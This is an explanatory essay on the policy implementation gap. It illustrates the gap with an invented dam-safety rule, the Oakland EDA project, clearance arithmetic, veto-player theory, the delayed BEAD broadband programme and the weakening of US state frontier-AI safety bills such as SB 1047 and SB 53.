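# The implementation gap: how the policymaking process distorts, weakens or reverses policies, and what this means for AI risk policy

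## What is the implementation gap?

The implementation gap is the difference between what people meant a policy to achieve and what governments and others do and achieve under it. For example, a legislature may pass a law on clean water, and ten years later the rivers may be as dirty as before. This may be because no agency had the money to enforce the law, because factories found a lawful way round it, or because it dealt with the wrong pollutant. Scholars of public policy have studied such cases since the early 1970s under the name "implementation", meaning the carrying out of policy. *Implementing Public Policy* (Hill and Hupe, 2002), a survey of the field, credits the phrase "implementation gap" to Andrew Dunsire's work of 1978.

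Most definitions cover only what happens after a government has decided what to do. *Research on Policy Implementation* (O'Toole, 2000) defines implementation as whatever develops between a government's apparent intention to do something, or to stop doing it, and the final impact. A wider definition also includes what a proposal loses before it becomes law. Anyone designing a policy to reduce a risk needs the wider definition, because a requirement that legislators have removed cannot reduce the risk, however faithfully officials carry out the rest.

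### One rule, from proposal to effect

In an invented example, a country has 4,000 dams more than five metres high, and several have burst. To reduce the number of bursts, a group of engineers proposes a rule for all dams above that height. The owner must pay an independent engineer to inspect the dam every year, and must repair any serious defect within twelve months.

The first losses come in the legislature. Farmers object to the cost, and the bill needs votes from farming districts. Its sponsors raise the minimum height for inspection to fifteen metres, which leaves 600 dams, and lengthen the interval between inspections from one year to five. The law will produce about 120 inspections a year instead of the 4,000 originally proposed. This removal or softening of requirements before adoption is called dilution. Counting inspections probably exaggerates the damage, since tall dams tend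 to hold back more water and a sensible legislator might have started with them anyway.

The law requires an "independent" engineer and the repair of "serious" defects, but defines neither word. The dam safety agency has to define them in delegated rules, which are the regulations, standards and guidance that settle what a law requires in practice. The dam owners' association sends experts to the consultation on these rules, while most people who live downstream do not know about it. The final rules count an engineer as independent if the owner does not employ her directly, even if her firm earns most of its income from that owner. They also define an inspection as a walk along the dam, with no test of the drains inside it.

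Two engineers at the agency then have to apply the rules while also handling flood warnings. They check that each report has arrived. When an owner says they can't afford the repair, the engineers usually grant another year, because a court case would take up half their time. Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, but after a few years of them the twelve-month deadline has little effect.

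The last stage is the policy's effect. Suppose all 120 reports arrive every year and owners eventually repair what the reports list. Dams may still burst at the old rate if most failures begin in the internal drains, which nobody inspects. Every rule rests on some theory of what causes the problem. Here, either the engineers had the wrong theory, or they had the right one and the agency's drafters cut the part about the drains.

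### Outputs, outcomes and whose intent

An output is what government does or produces under a policy, such as rules, inspections and reports. An outcome is the resulting change in the world, in this case fewer burst dams. Inputs are resources such as money and staff. People often confuse all three. Hill and Hupe give the example of politicians who worry about crime and call for more police on the street, as if more officers (an input) would automatically reduce crime (an outcome). Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to policy. A run of dry winters would reduce dam failures with or without inspections. This is a good reason to distinguish, as O'Toole does, between action on behalf of a policy and the policy's ultimate impact on the problem.

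Policy intent means the goals stated for a policy by the people who proposed or adopted it. A law passed by compromise often has no single intent to measure it against. The engineers who proposed the dam law wanted fewer burst dams. Some legislators who voted for it told their constituents that it would protect the towns downstream, while others said they had kept the cost to farmers down. Both groups may have been sincere, but 120 inspections a year keep costs down much better than they protect the towns.

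The political scientist Paul Sabatier spent years testing a model of effective implementation that called for clear and consistent objectives, and concluded that very few programmes have them. The vast majority, he writes in *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change* (Sabatier, 2005), have many partly conflicting aims. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and do research useful to their region, but also belong to a national system in which students could transfer credits and academics elsewhere would judge the research. After ten years the colleges were rated excellent on very few of these aims but satisfactory on all of them. Sabatier would judge such a programme by whether it performs acceptably on every aim at once, and by that test the colleges did well. Someone who cared only about regional research could still find a gap.

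Whether a policy seems to have failed also depends on where an observer looks for its goals. Critics called Britain's Open University a failure because it did not meet the needs of working-class students. According to Sabatier, they confused the political rhetoric around the reform with the objectives in its legal documents.

Calling something a gap is therefore a value judgement, as Hill and Hupe insist, because the observer compares what happened with an expectation based on their own values or those of somebody involved. Whether every gap is also a failure is a separate dispute. But the judgement need not be arbitrary. Once it is clear whose goals provide the standard, whether they were met is a question of fact, such as whether fewer dams burst.

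### Six ways of going wrong

The dam rule could disappoint the engineers in at least six different ways.

| What goes wrong | How it would look with the dam rule |
|---|---|
| Dilution before adoption | The law covers 600 dams, where the proposal covered 4,000. |
| No execution | Owners send no reports, and the agency has nobody to chase them. |
| Execution without effect | Reports arrive and repairs follow, but dams burst as often as before. |
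| Ageing | Storms grow heavier, while the rules still refer to the rainfall of fifty years ago. |
| Reversal | Owners who cannot afford repairs abandon their dams, and more of them burst. |
| Unactionable from the start | The proposal depends on a sensor that nobody can build in time, or on authority over dams in a neighbouring country. |

This kind of ageing is called policy drift. A reversal is a perverse effect, which is an unintended effect that worsens the problem the policy was supposed to reduce. An option is actionable if a government could adopt it and carry it out with the authority, skills, techniques and political support that exist or can be built in time.

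Nobody could tell from a burst dam alone which of the six had happened, but they need very different remedies. More inspectors would help if owners were ignoring the rule. They would not help if the inspections missed the drains, and they could do harm if the cost of repairs was already leading owners to abandon their dams. A single policy can have several of these problems at once, as the dam rule did by the time the agency had finished with it.

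### How the research began

Research on implementation grew out of disappointment with American social programmes of the 1960s, above all the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's set of measures against poverty and its causes. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal development project in Oakland, California, made the subject famous. Pressman and Wildavsky believed that almost nobody had studied implementation before, which O'Toole considers a great exaggeration. Sandfort, Roll and Moulton point to a 1949 study in which the sociologist Philip Selznick described how local conditions and leaders reshaped the goals of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development scheme.

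Scholars usually divide the work since then into three generations. In the 1970s researchers mostly wrote detailed studies of single cases. From the late 1970s through the 1980s they built causal models that listed the conditions under which officials will carry out a law well. The lists became long, and O'Toole quotes a colleague's description of the resulting theory as "forty-seven variables that completely explain five case studies". In 1990 Malcolm Goggin and colleagues proposed a third generation of research, with clearly defined variables, hypotheses drawn from theory, statistical tests, comparisons across places and policies, and study periods of at least five to ten years.

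The field followed that programme only partly. Saetren (2014), in *Implementing the third generation research paradigm in policy implementation research*, examined 547 articles from the core journals of political science and public administration, 401 of them with some empirical data. Single-case studies made up 72% of the empirical articles up to 1979, 42% in the 1980s and 39% in the 2000s. The share that tested hypotheses in some form rose from 10% to 46%. The share that followed a policy over a long period did not grow; it was 22% at the start and 16% at the end. The earliest figures are rough, because Saetren left out books and that period contains only 32 empirical articles. He also found 19 core-journal articles on the subject from before 1970, which moves the start of the first generation back by at least a decade.

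This history affects how far the findings can be trusted. A good case study can show how a particular policy went wrong, but not how often policies do, and researchers are more likely to write up a striking failure than a programme that ran as planned. Many early studies also looked at a programme for only three or four years. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, argues that they judged too soon and that assessments made after a decade or so were fairer.

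### The question reaches AI risk

Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk (2019) applied this question to AI risk in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They use the term mainly for catastrophic harm from advanced AI, for example from systems whose goals do not match human values or from new weapons that make war more likely. Researchers had already proposed many remedies, from a moratorium on research to an international treaty, but few had asked what happens to a remedy once a government takes it up.

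Their central claim is that the processes that create and implement policies often distort the original policy, make it fall short of the intended outcome, make it work against that outcome, or leave certain options unactionable. Unactionable options are easy to overlook because an option that never becomes a bill leaves no failed programme to study.

Perry and Uuk use the example of a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for a limited AI system that would watch the world and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. They imagine a "Policy X" to set this up, and ask whether a government could realistically implement it and whether it would still produce the intended outputs and outcomes after passing through the legislature and the executive. They also ask whether the surveillance apparatus might spread to other purposes over the years, and what the policy's designers could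 do beforehand, such as writing oversight into the policy itself. They want a new field of research on such questions, which they call AI policymaking strategy.

The claim is plausible, but the paper does not support the word "often" with a count of policies. It applies general theories of policymaking to AI, and Policy X is hypothetical. In 2019 there was hardly any legislation on catastrophic AI risk to examine, so the evidence has to come mostly from case studies in other fields, with all their weaknesses.

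Perry and Uuk acknowledge other limits. They describe the paper as a broad overview meant to start a conversation. It concentrates on federal republics and leaves out the international governance of AI, which is a large omission because several of the remedies they list are international. They concede that if theories of domestic policymaking turn out not to apply between states, the usefulness of the approach will depend on how much domestic policy alone can reduce the risk. They also leave out several rival theories of the policy process and rely on a heavily criticized model.

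### The stages model and its critics

That model divides policymaking into stages. Perry and Uuk's version has five: identifying a problem and putting it on the agenda, formulating a policy, adopting it, implementing it and evaluating it. Sabatier wrote in 1991 that the model had outlived its usefulness, in large part because it is not a causal theory. It puts events in order but doesn't explain what drives them, either within a stage or from one stage to the next.

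Sabatier later also argued that the model often gets the order of events wrong. Evaluations of old programmes put new problems on the agenda, and officials make policy while they implement vague laws, as the dam agency did when it decided who counts as independent. He added that the model encourages a top-down view centred on one major law, when most fields have many overlapping laws and programmes at several levels of government, and none of them dominates. He came to think the model was fundamentally flawed, and turned to a framework about coalitions that compete over a policy area for ten years or more.

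*Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* (Hudson, Hunter and Peckham, 2019) describes a top-down view that still appeals to many policymakers, in which intentions always precede action, goals determine instruments and instruments determine results, and forming a policy matters more than carrying it out. Taking the stages of policymaking literally is also a practical danger, because it can easily lead someone to hold all three beliefs.

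Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2016) report that the model is still the dominant way of describing policymaking, partly because it is simple and can accommodate many different tasks, and partly because many scholars would like policymaking to be logical. Neither reason shows that the model is accurate, but Hill and Hupe offer a better defence. They accept that policy continues to take shape during implementation, but keep the stages as an aid to analysis because each directs attention to a different part of the context, where different factors are at work.

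Dividing policymaking into stages is enough to show where intent gets lost, such as when sponsors trade away a clause in committee, officials draft a definition, or an inspector grants a one-year extension. The stages don't explain why it gets lost, and the causes differ from one stage to another. A theory of bargaining can explain why 4,000 dams became 600, but not why two overworked engineers stopped enforcing a deadline.

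## Why do policies that everyone supports fail to be carried out?

A programme can have a law, a budget and hardly any opponents, and still achieve almost nothing. The standard example is the Oakland project, which Pressman and Wildavsky traced in *Implementation* from its announcement to its meagre result. They attributed the failure mainly to the number of people who had to agree.

### The Oakland project

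In 1965 Congress created and funded a programme of public works to help struggling local economies. Businesses that benefited were supposed to hire the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the Commerce Department, ran the programme and concentrated on Oakland. In 1966 it had $23 million for the city and announced that its projects there would produce 3,000 jobs.

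The money had to pass through several steps before it could create jobs. The EDA would fund the Port of Oakland, a local public agency. The Port would build a terminal and an aircraft maintenance hangar, and lease the hangar to World Airways, a private airline. World Airways would hire unemployed local people for construction work and for more skilled maintenance jobs. Many would need training first, which the EDA and the airline were to arrange together.

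The EDA wanted the power to take money back if the airline hired too few of the people the project was meant to help. World Airways objected, and after long negotiations it agreed only to put a hiring plan in the contract. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used the request to press the airline about hiring, then turned the Port down in early 1969, and meanwhile the hangar was not being built. At about the same time, World Airways replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

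The training scheme needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, California's employment department, and units of the federal Department of Labor and Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Reviews and negotiations lasted nearly two years. Then HEW vetoed the plan, and the airline withdrew.

The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans did not go out until mid-1971, five years after the EDA had announced 3,000 jobs. The government spent about $10 million and stopped the project before spending the other $13 million. By then the projects had created fewer than 100 jobs, few if any of which went to the long-term unemployed.

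O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, sums up the puzzle: the money was available, local actors seemed well disposed and there appeared to be very little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had been carried out. Pressman and Wildavsky described the causes as "of a prosaic and everyday character" and found no villain. Participants had to approve one thing after another and then stick to what they had agreed.

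Someone can sincerely support a project's aim and still hold it up. An official may have more urgent work, be bound by a rule the plan does not meet, or disagree about who should be in charge. The Port wanted a hangar, and the airline wanted to lease one on good terms. Neither opposed jobs for the unemployed, but neither would lose much if the jobs came late. The jobs were the main purpose only for the EDA, which could not build the hangar or hire workers itself.

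Even so, Oakland involved real conflict as well as friendly people getting in one another's way. In the dispute over taking money back, the parties had conflicting interests over who should bear the risk if the hiring failed, and the training scheme ended in an outright refusal. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story after the event. A single case used this way can suggest a theory but cannot also test it.

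### The arithmetic of clearances

A clearance is an agreement that one actor must give before a programme can go forward. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 of them in Oakland. Suppose that each clearance succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then all n clearances succeed with probability p^n.

With 70 clearances, the programme has a roughly even chance (0.49) of success if each clearance has a 0.99 probability of being granted. The chance drops to 0.03 if that probability is 0.95, and to 0.0006 if it is 0.90. An official who agrees to nine requests in ten is cooperative by most standards, but a programme that needs approval from seven such officials has a less than even chance. This is why the book's subtitle calls it amazing "that federal programs work at all". The same kind of arithmetic applies to veto players in legislation, the people or bodies who must consent to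 a change in the law.

Pressman and Wildavsky also point out that even if everyone eventually agrees, so that p is 1, each agreement takes time. If a third of the 70 clearances take one week each, a third take three weeks and a third take six, and they come one after another, the total is 233 weeks, or about four and a half years. Each wait would look reasonable to the person responsible for it. If all the officials could decide at the same time, the process would take six weeks, so the length of the delay depends heavily on how many clearances have to wait for an earlier one.

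Long delays also make new clearances necessary. Building costs rise, as they did for the Port, and somebody has to approve the extra money. The people who made the original agreement leave, and their successors want to review it.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Some federal programmes plainly work. If the formula is right, this should almost never happen unless officials hardly ever refuse anything. Elinor Bowen addressed this paradox in 1982, using probability theory to show that a programme can have a much higher chance of success when the people running it can respond to a refusal.

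They can, for example, ask again after a refusal. Suppose p is 0.90 and an official who refuses will consider a second request afresh. A clearance then fails only if both requests fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Each clearance succeeds with probability 0.99, and all 70 succeed with probability 0.49. Allowing a third request raises the probability that all 70 succeed to 0.93.

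They can also package clearances, so that a group of participants settles several questions in one decision. If 70 clearances are grouped into 10 packages, each with a 0.90 chance of approval, the chance of all 10 being approved is 0.35.

| Chance that each request succeeds | 70 clearances, one try each | 70 clearances, up to two tries | 70 clearances, up to three tries | Ten packages, one try each |
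|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Bowen's third tactic is to start a bandwagon, in which each agreement makes the next one more likely. Suppose the first official has a 0.10 chance of refusing, and each agreement cuts the next official's chance by a tenth, to 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. The probability that all 70 agree is then about 0.36, compared with 0.0006 if the chance stayed at 0.10. The last tactic is to drop the parts of the policy that need the most approvals. This may save the programme, but its supporters lose some of what they wanted from it.

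These calculations are themselves optimistic. A department that rejects a plan because of a legal rule will reject it again next month unless somebody changes the plan or the rule. Packaging helps only if it changes how people decide, perhaps by letting them trade concessions. If each of the seven officials in a package still has an independent 0.10 chance of refusing, the package has a 0.48 chance of success, and the chance that all ten packages succeed is 0.0006, the same as without packaging. Persistence also takes time, so it reduces the risk of refusal but increases the delay.

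Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and asked whether the original model describes real programmes at all. He tested the model's sensitivity and found that its apparent proof depends on its assumptions and on how the calculation is done, and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation, and that successful programmes may need organizations that depend on one another, whereas the model treats them as independent.

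The second objection is the most damaging to the numbers. A programme has an even chance of success if p = 0.99 and almost none if p = 0.90, and nobody had measured p. The formula therefore cannot predict how often programmes fail, and the figure of 0.0006 should not be quoted as a prediction. The formula also does not suit a programme that can go ahead without some of its clearances, or go round an agency that refuses.

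It is still true, more modestly, that if a programme really needs every one of its clearances, adding another that might fail, without making the others easier to get, lowers its chances of success whatever p is. The point about delay is more secure because it requires no estimate of p, only that agreements take time and that some must wait for others. Observers can infer little about a programme's chances of success or its likely delays from support for its aim.

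### A recent test: rural broadband

The American rural broadband programme shows how long a policy can be delayed without anyone finally rejecting it. In November 2021 Congress passed a bipartisan infrastructure law that provided $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), to bring fast internet to homes and businesses that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like the EDA, is part of the Commerce Department, distributes the money to 56 states and territories, which choose the companies that build the networks.

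NTIA's original rules had nine steps:

1. The state sends a letter of intent.
2. It requests money for planning.
3. It writes a five-year action plan.
4. NTIA announces how much each state can have.
5. The state submits an initial proposal, in two volumes.
6. It runs a challenge process to settle which addresses lack adequate service.
7. It selects the companies.
8. NTIA releases 20% of the funding.
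9. The state submits a final proposal, and NTIA releases the rest.

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined 18 of the 56 grants to see how long NTIA's reviews took. Commerce OIG's *Audit of NTIA's Review* (2026) found that reviewing the letter of intent took 130 days on average, although reviewers had to confirm little more than that the state was eligible and the letter was complete. Reviews averaged 60 days for the request for planning money, 36 for the five-year plan, and 92 and 211 for the two volumes of the initial proposal, which were reviewed partly at the same time. These figures include the time states spent correcting their documents. The auditors chose the sample partly for risk, so the averages may not hold for all 56 grants.

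In that sample, the first letter arrived in May 2022 and NTIA approved the last initial proposal in November 2024. NTIA set a deadline for only one of the five documents, the five-year plan, and missed it in 10 of the 18 cases. It told the auditors that it had to wait for a federal coverage map and that the states' documents needed a lot of back and forth.

By then some states were choosing companies. In June 2025, a few months after a change of administration, NTIA redesigned the programme. It removed the preference for fibre-optic cable, dropped requirements on labour and climate, and told the states to look for lower costs. They had 90 days to comply. Clark (2026) reports in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* that Michigan had already run a full selection round with 392 applications, and that every state had to rescind its provisional awards and start over.

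By 31 October 2025, nearly four years after the law was signed, the states and territories had drawn down $340.6 million of their $41.6 billion in awards, or 0.82%, according to Commerce OIG's *NTIA Broadband Programs* (2026). The first tower began working on 1 May 2026, in Louisiana, and the first household was connected on 14 May, in Nebraska, according to *Minnesota's First BEAD Contract Lands* (2026), from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. The Free State Foundation's *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (2026) counts 1,641 days from the signing of the law to the first household connection.

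NTIA approved Illinois's final proposal, the last of the 56, on 25 August 2026. *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the approved plans cover 3.79 million locations and $18.19 billion of building work. In early September NTIA had still not said how states could use the more than $21 billion that remained.

Building could not start immediately after approval. New Mexico signed its first contract in October 2026, with an electricity cooperative that will connect 3,935 locations. Before starting work, the cooperative must meet requirements including environmental reviews, permits, and Tribal and historic certifications (Krishnan, 2026, *New Mexico Signs First Federal BEAD Broadband Agreement*). The state expects the cooperative to finish in 2030. In November the states received lists of more addresses that may qualify for a new funding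 round. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) describes this as the start of another nine-month process. Federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) expect the whole programme to be completed in "2030 and beyond" (*Broadband Deployment*, 2026).

The formula p^n explains very little of this if it is read simply as a chance of refusal, because all 56 states and territories eventually won approval. Bowen's tactic of persistence describes what happened much better. Minnesota's plan went through more than 18 rounds of corrections before NTIA accepted it. But each round took time, and because the first awards were still provisional when the administration changed, the new officials could cancel them. Participants in Oakland had trouble keeping to their agreements for a few years, and BEAD's agreements had to last through a presidential election.

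Delay has also made building more expensive. In *In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More*, Saxena (2026) reports that Maryland's broadband director said in November 2026 that construction costs had risen by 40% since the redesign, and by 70% in some cases. But in the new round, NTIA will base each state's funding limit on the average cost in its earlier plan. In *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill*, Keith (2026) reports a former federal official's warning that these averages include cheap satellite connections, while the addresses still to be served may be among the most expensive.

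It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the original steps and how much from the redesign, because nobody can observe when the first household would have been connected under the old rules. NTIA's current leadership blames the previous administration's requirements, and the first planning documents did take more than two years. But the redesign also made states repeat work. *Phase II Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation* (2026), a study for broadband practitioners, concludes that the extra planning pushed the rollout into 2026, while other changes might bring the completion date forward.

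### Were the steps worth the time?

The steps were meant to guard against defaults and fraud. In an earlier federal scheme, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, more than a third of the providers defaulted on their awards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rural-Focused $42 Billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program Becomes Operational*. A provider that defaults can leave a district without service for years. The inspector general had also warned that NTIA increased the risk of fraud in a programme for tribal lands by relying on applicants to certify their own claims. In July 2026, GAO found that BEAD was vulnerable too, because there are more openings for fraud when money passes from a federal agency through states to contractors. GAO identified no proven case tied directly to the programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GAO Flags BEAD as Vulnerable to Fraud* (2026).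 That may be because the checks were effective, or because the programme had so far paid out very little.

Waiting may even have saved money. Preliminary data in the *Phase II* study suggest that the number of eligible locations has fallen by more than half since 2022. In Illinois, new coverage maps showed that many addresses due for a satellite connection already had service or were in the wrong category, and a faster programme might have paid to connect some of them.

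The checks may have taken longer than they needed to, and officials may not have made them carefully. The inspector general's auditors sampled 18 grants and found a problem with NTIA's records for at least one stage of review in every one. For 11 of the 18 five-year plans, NTIA had no complete record of how reviewers had reached their conclusions. Some of the reviews may still have been thorough, but the files are too incomplete to show whether they were. Some steps are also easier to defend than others. The challenge process is fairly easy to defend because it is meant to keep subsidies away from homes that already have service. NTIA also took an average of 130 days to clear the letter in which a state said that it wanted to take part, and it is much harder to see what waste that prevented.

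## How are policies weakened before they become law?

Legislators usually agree to a policy only if it is changed. In the dam example, those from the farming districts agreed to a version of the engineers' rule that covered 600 dams instead of 4,000. An official who reviews a grant application can often only approve it or send it back, but legislators can rewrite a bill, and sponsors who expect to lose a vote will often rewrite it beforehand. The arithmetic of clearances leaves out these changes because it counts only agreement and refusal.

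### What veto players will accept

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy, which depends on their veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. Some have a veto under the constitution, such as a second chamber, while others are political parties, such as the partners in a coalition government.

In the simplest version of the theory, each veto player has a favourite policy and accepts any proposal closer to it than the current law is. Suppose the law requires no dam inspections, and the only question is how many to require each year. The lower house would like 2,000 and will accept any number up to 4,000, which is as far from 2,000 as zero is. The upper house would like 1,000 and will accept up to 2,000. The governor would like 300 and will accept up to 600.

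| Veto player added | Favourite number | Most it would accept | Most that can now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower house | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Upper house | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Governor | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Budget committee | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Coalition partner that wants no inspections | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper house and the governor each narrow the range of laws that can pass. The budget committee makes no difference because it would accept everything the governor would, which Wikisum's notes on Tsebelis's later book call absorption. The coalition partner blocks every change. So the number of veto players matters less than how far apart their positions are and where the current law stands.

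The result also depends on who makes the final offer. If the two houses and the governor are the only veto players, and the lower house can present the others with a finished bill, it will propose 600 inspections or slightly fewer. If the governor can set the terms, the law will require 300.

The limits are looser in practice because bills have many clauses, and a veto player who dislikes one may accept it in return for another. American legislators can also override a governor's veto if they have enough votes. Once a law has passed, veto players protect it, because nobody can repeal it without their agreement.

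### Agencies that opponents help to design

Some opponents lack the votes to stop a law but have enough to make its supporters bargain. Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that these opponents try to shape the agency that will carry out the law. They "want structures that work against effective performance" (quoted in Wikisum's notes on Moe). They ask for rights to present evidence, to appeal and to delay. They also want politicians to control appointments and the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences.

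Supporters of the law can make the agency clumsy too. They know they will lose power one day, so they write rigid instructions that a hostile successor cannot easily change. Presidents then add their own arrangements. Moe gives the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. Unions worried about future governments, so they burdened OSHA with awkward procedures to force it to act. In the compromise, business got the work split among three bodies. The Department of Labor wrote the rules and inspected workplaces, a research institute in another department studied the hazards, and a separate commission heard employers' appeals.

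Moe's evidence comes from three agencies and has the usual limits of case studies. Motives are also hard to infer from an agency's structure. For example, a right of appeal slows an agency down but also protects people from its mistakes.

### Laws that reassure the public

Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) describes how legislators can satisfy both the public and the companies a law regulates, by giving the public strong language and the companies weak provisions. Few people can follow a regulator's work from week to week, so most stop worrying about a threat once a law with a reassuring name passes, and don't realize they have lost. Companies with money at stake keep following the exemptions, the budget and the decisions in individual cases. Edelman drew on studies of American business regulation, including antitrust law, which found that firms had kept much of what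 the laws were supposed to take from them.

Public calm after a law passes is poor evidence for this theory, since people would also stop worrying if the law worked. Better evidence comes from comparing the aims legislators declare at the start of a law with the duties they impose later in it.

### Regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of regulatory capture as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, almost any successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying that improves a law. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition, in which an industry co-opts regulation so that the regulation puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. A critic who alleges capture in this sense has to show both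 that the industry had influence and that the public was worse off as a result.

Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that fast-moving technology makes capture more likely, because officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from the companies that have it. Some critics fear that large AI companies will use this position to obtain burdensome rules that keep out smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions this fear, observing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups threatened by AI could also try to sway a regulator.

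Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The most common channel was agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up, which came up in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Influence through the media and through the companies' prestige came up in 7 each.

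These figures count interviews and cannot be converted into a number of weakened laws. Interviews are good for finding channels that leave few public traces, such as a legislator's respect for a famous laboratory. But the 17 experts were reporting their own judgements, and a different 17 might have stressed different channels. The study also could not show what policymakers would have done without the companies. Finding out what a bill lost requires comparing its versions.

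### Frontier AI law in three states

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In all of the texts, the rules apply above a compute threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York, as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
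|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above the compute threshold whose training run cost over $100 million; large computing clusters | Developers above the compute threshold; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers above the compute threshold with over $100 million in computing costs | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Duty of care or release ban | Both | Neither | Release ban | Neither | Neither |
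| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

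SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 give developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required that before training a model, a developer protect it from theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Developers could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

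Amendments had already weakened the bill considerably by then. Legislators amended it at least nine times between March and August, judging by the April version and LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The March version would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In August, Wiener announced amendments that responded to objections from the AI company Anthropic and others in the industry. They dropped the planned regulator, removed criminal penalties for false statements to it, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. They also restricted the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred.

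The final text replaced the regulator with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve rules that another agency wrote, including yearly updates of the compute threshold. This resembles the divided structures that Moe described, although the bill also barred members from having a financial interest in companies the board regulated, which protects against capture.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that the bill's vocal critics largely maintained their position despite the concessions. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

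Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk in how people used them, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. It would have covered a large model used in a harmless setting but not a small one used in a dangerous setting. But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a test of company revenue. Revenue is even less related to how people use a model. Newsom may have objected less to regulating by size because SB 53 imposed lighter duties.

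SB 53, also Wiener's bill, followed a report by an expert group that Newsom had set up. It too was narrowed before it became law. In mid-2025, a California State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect smaller startups. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, a much weaker rule than SB 1047's requirement that they have that ability. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has no shutdown clause and sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. Amendments of 5 September gave the law its final form, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The public record is clearer about these dates than about who asked for each change, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology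 industry.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer decides most of the commitments in it. The legislature says in its opening statement of purpose that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later clause imposes a general duty to do so. This fits Edelman's account fairly well, except that the legislature openly states in the same sentence that the law's aim is more transparency.

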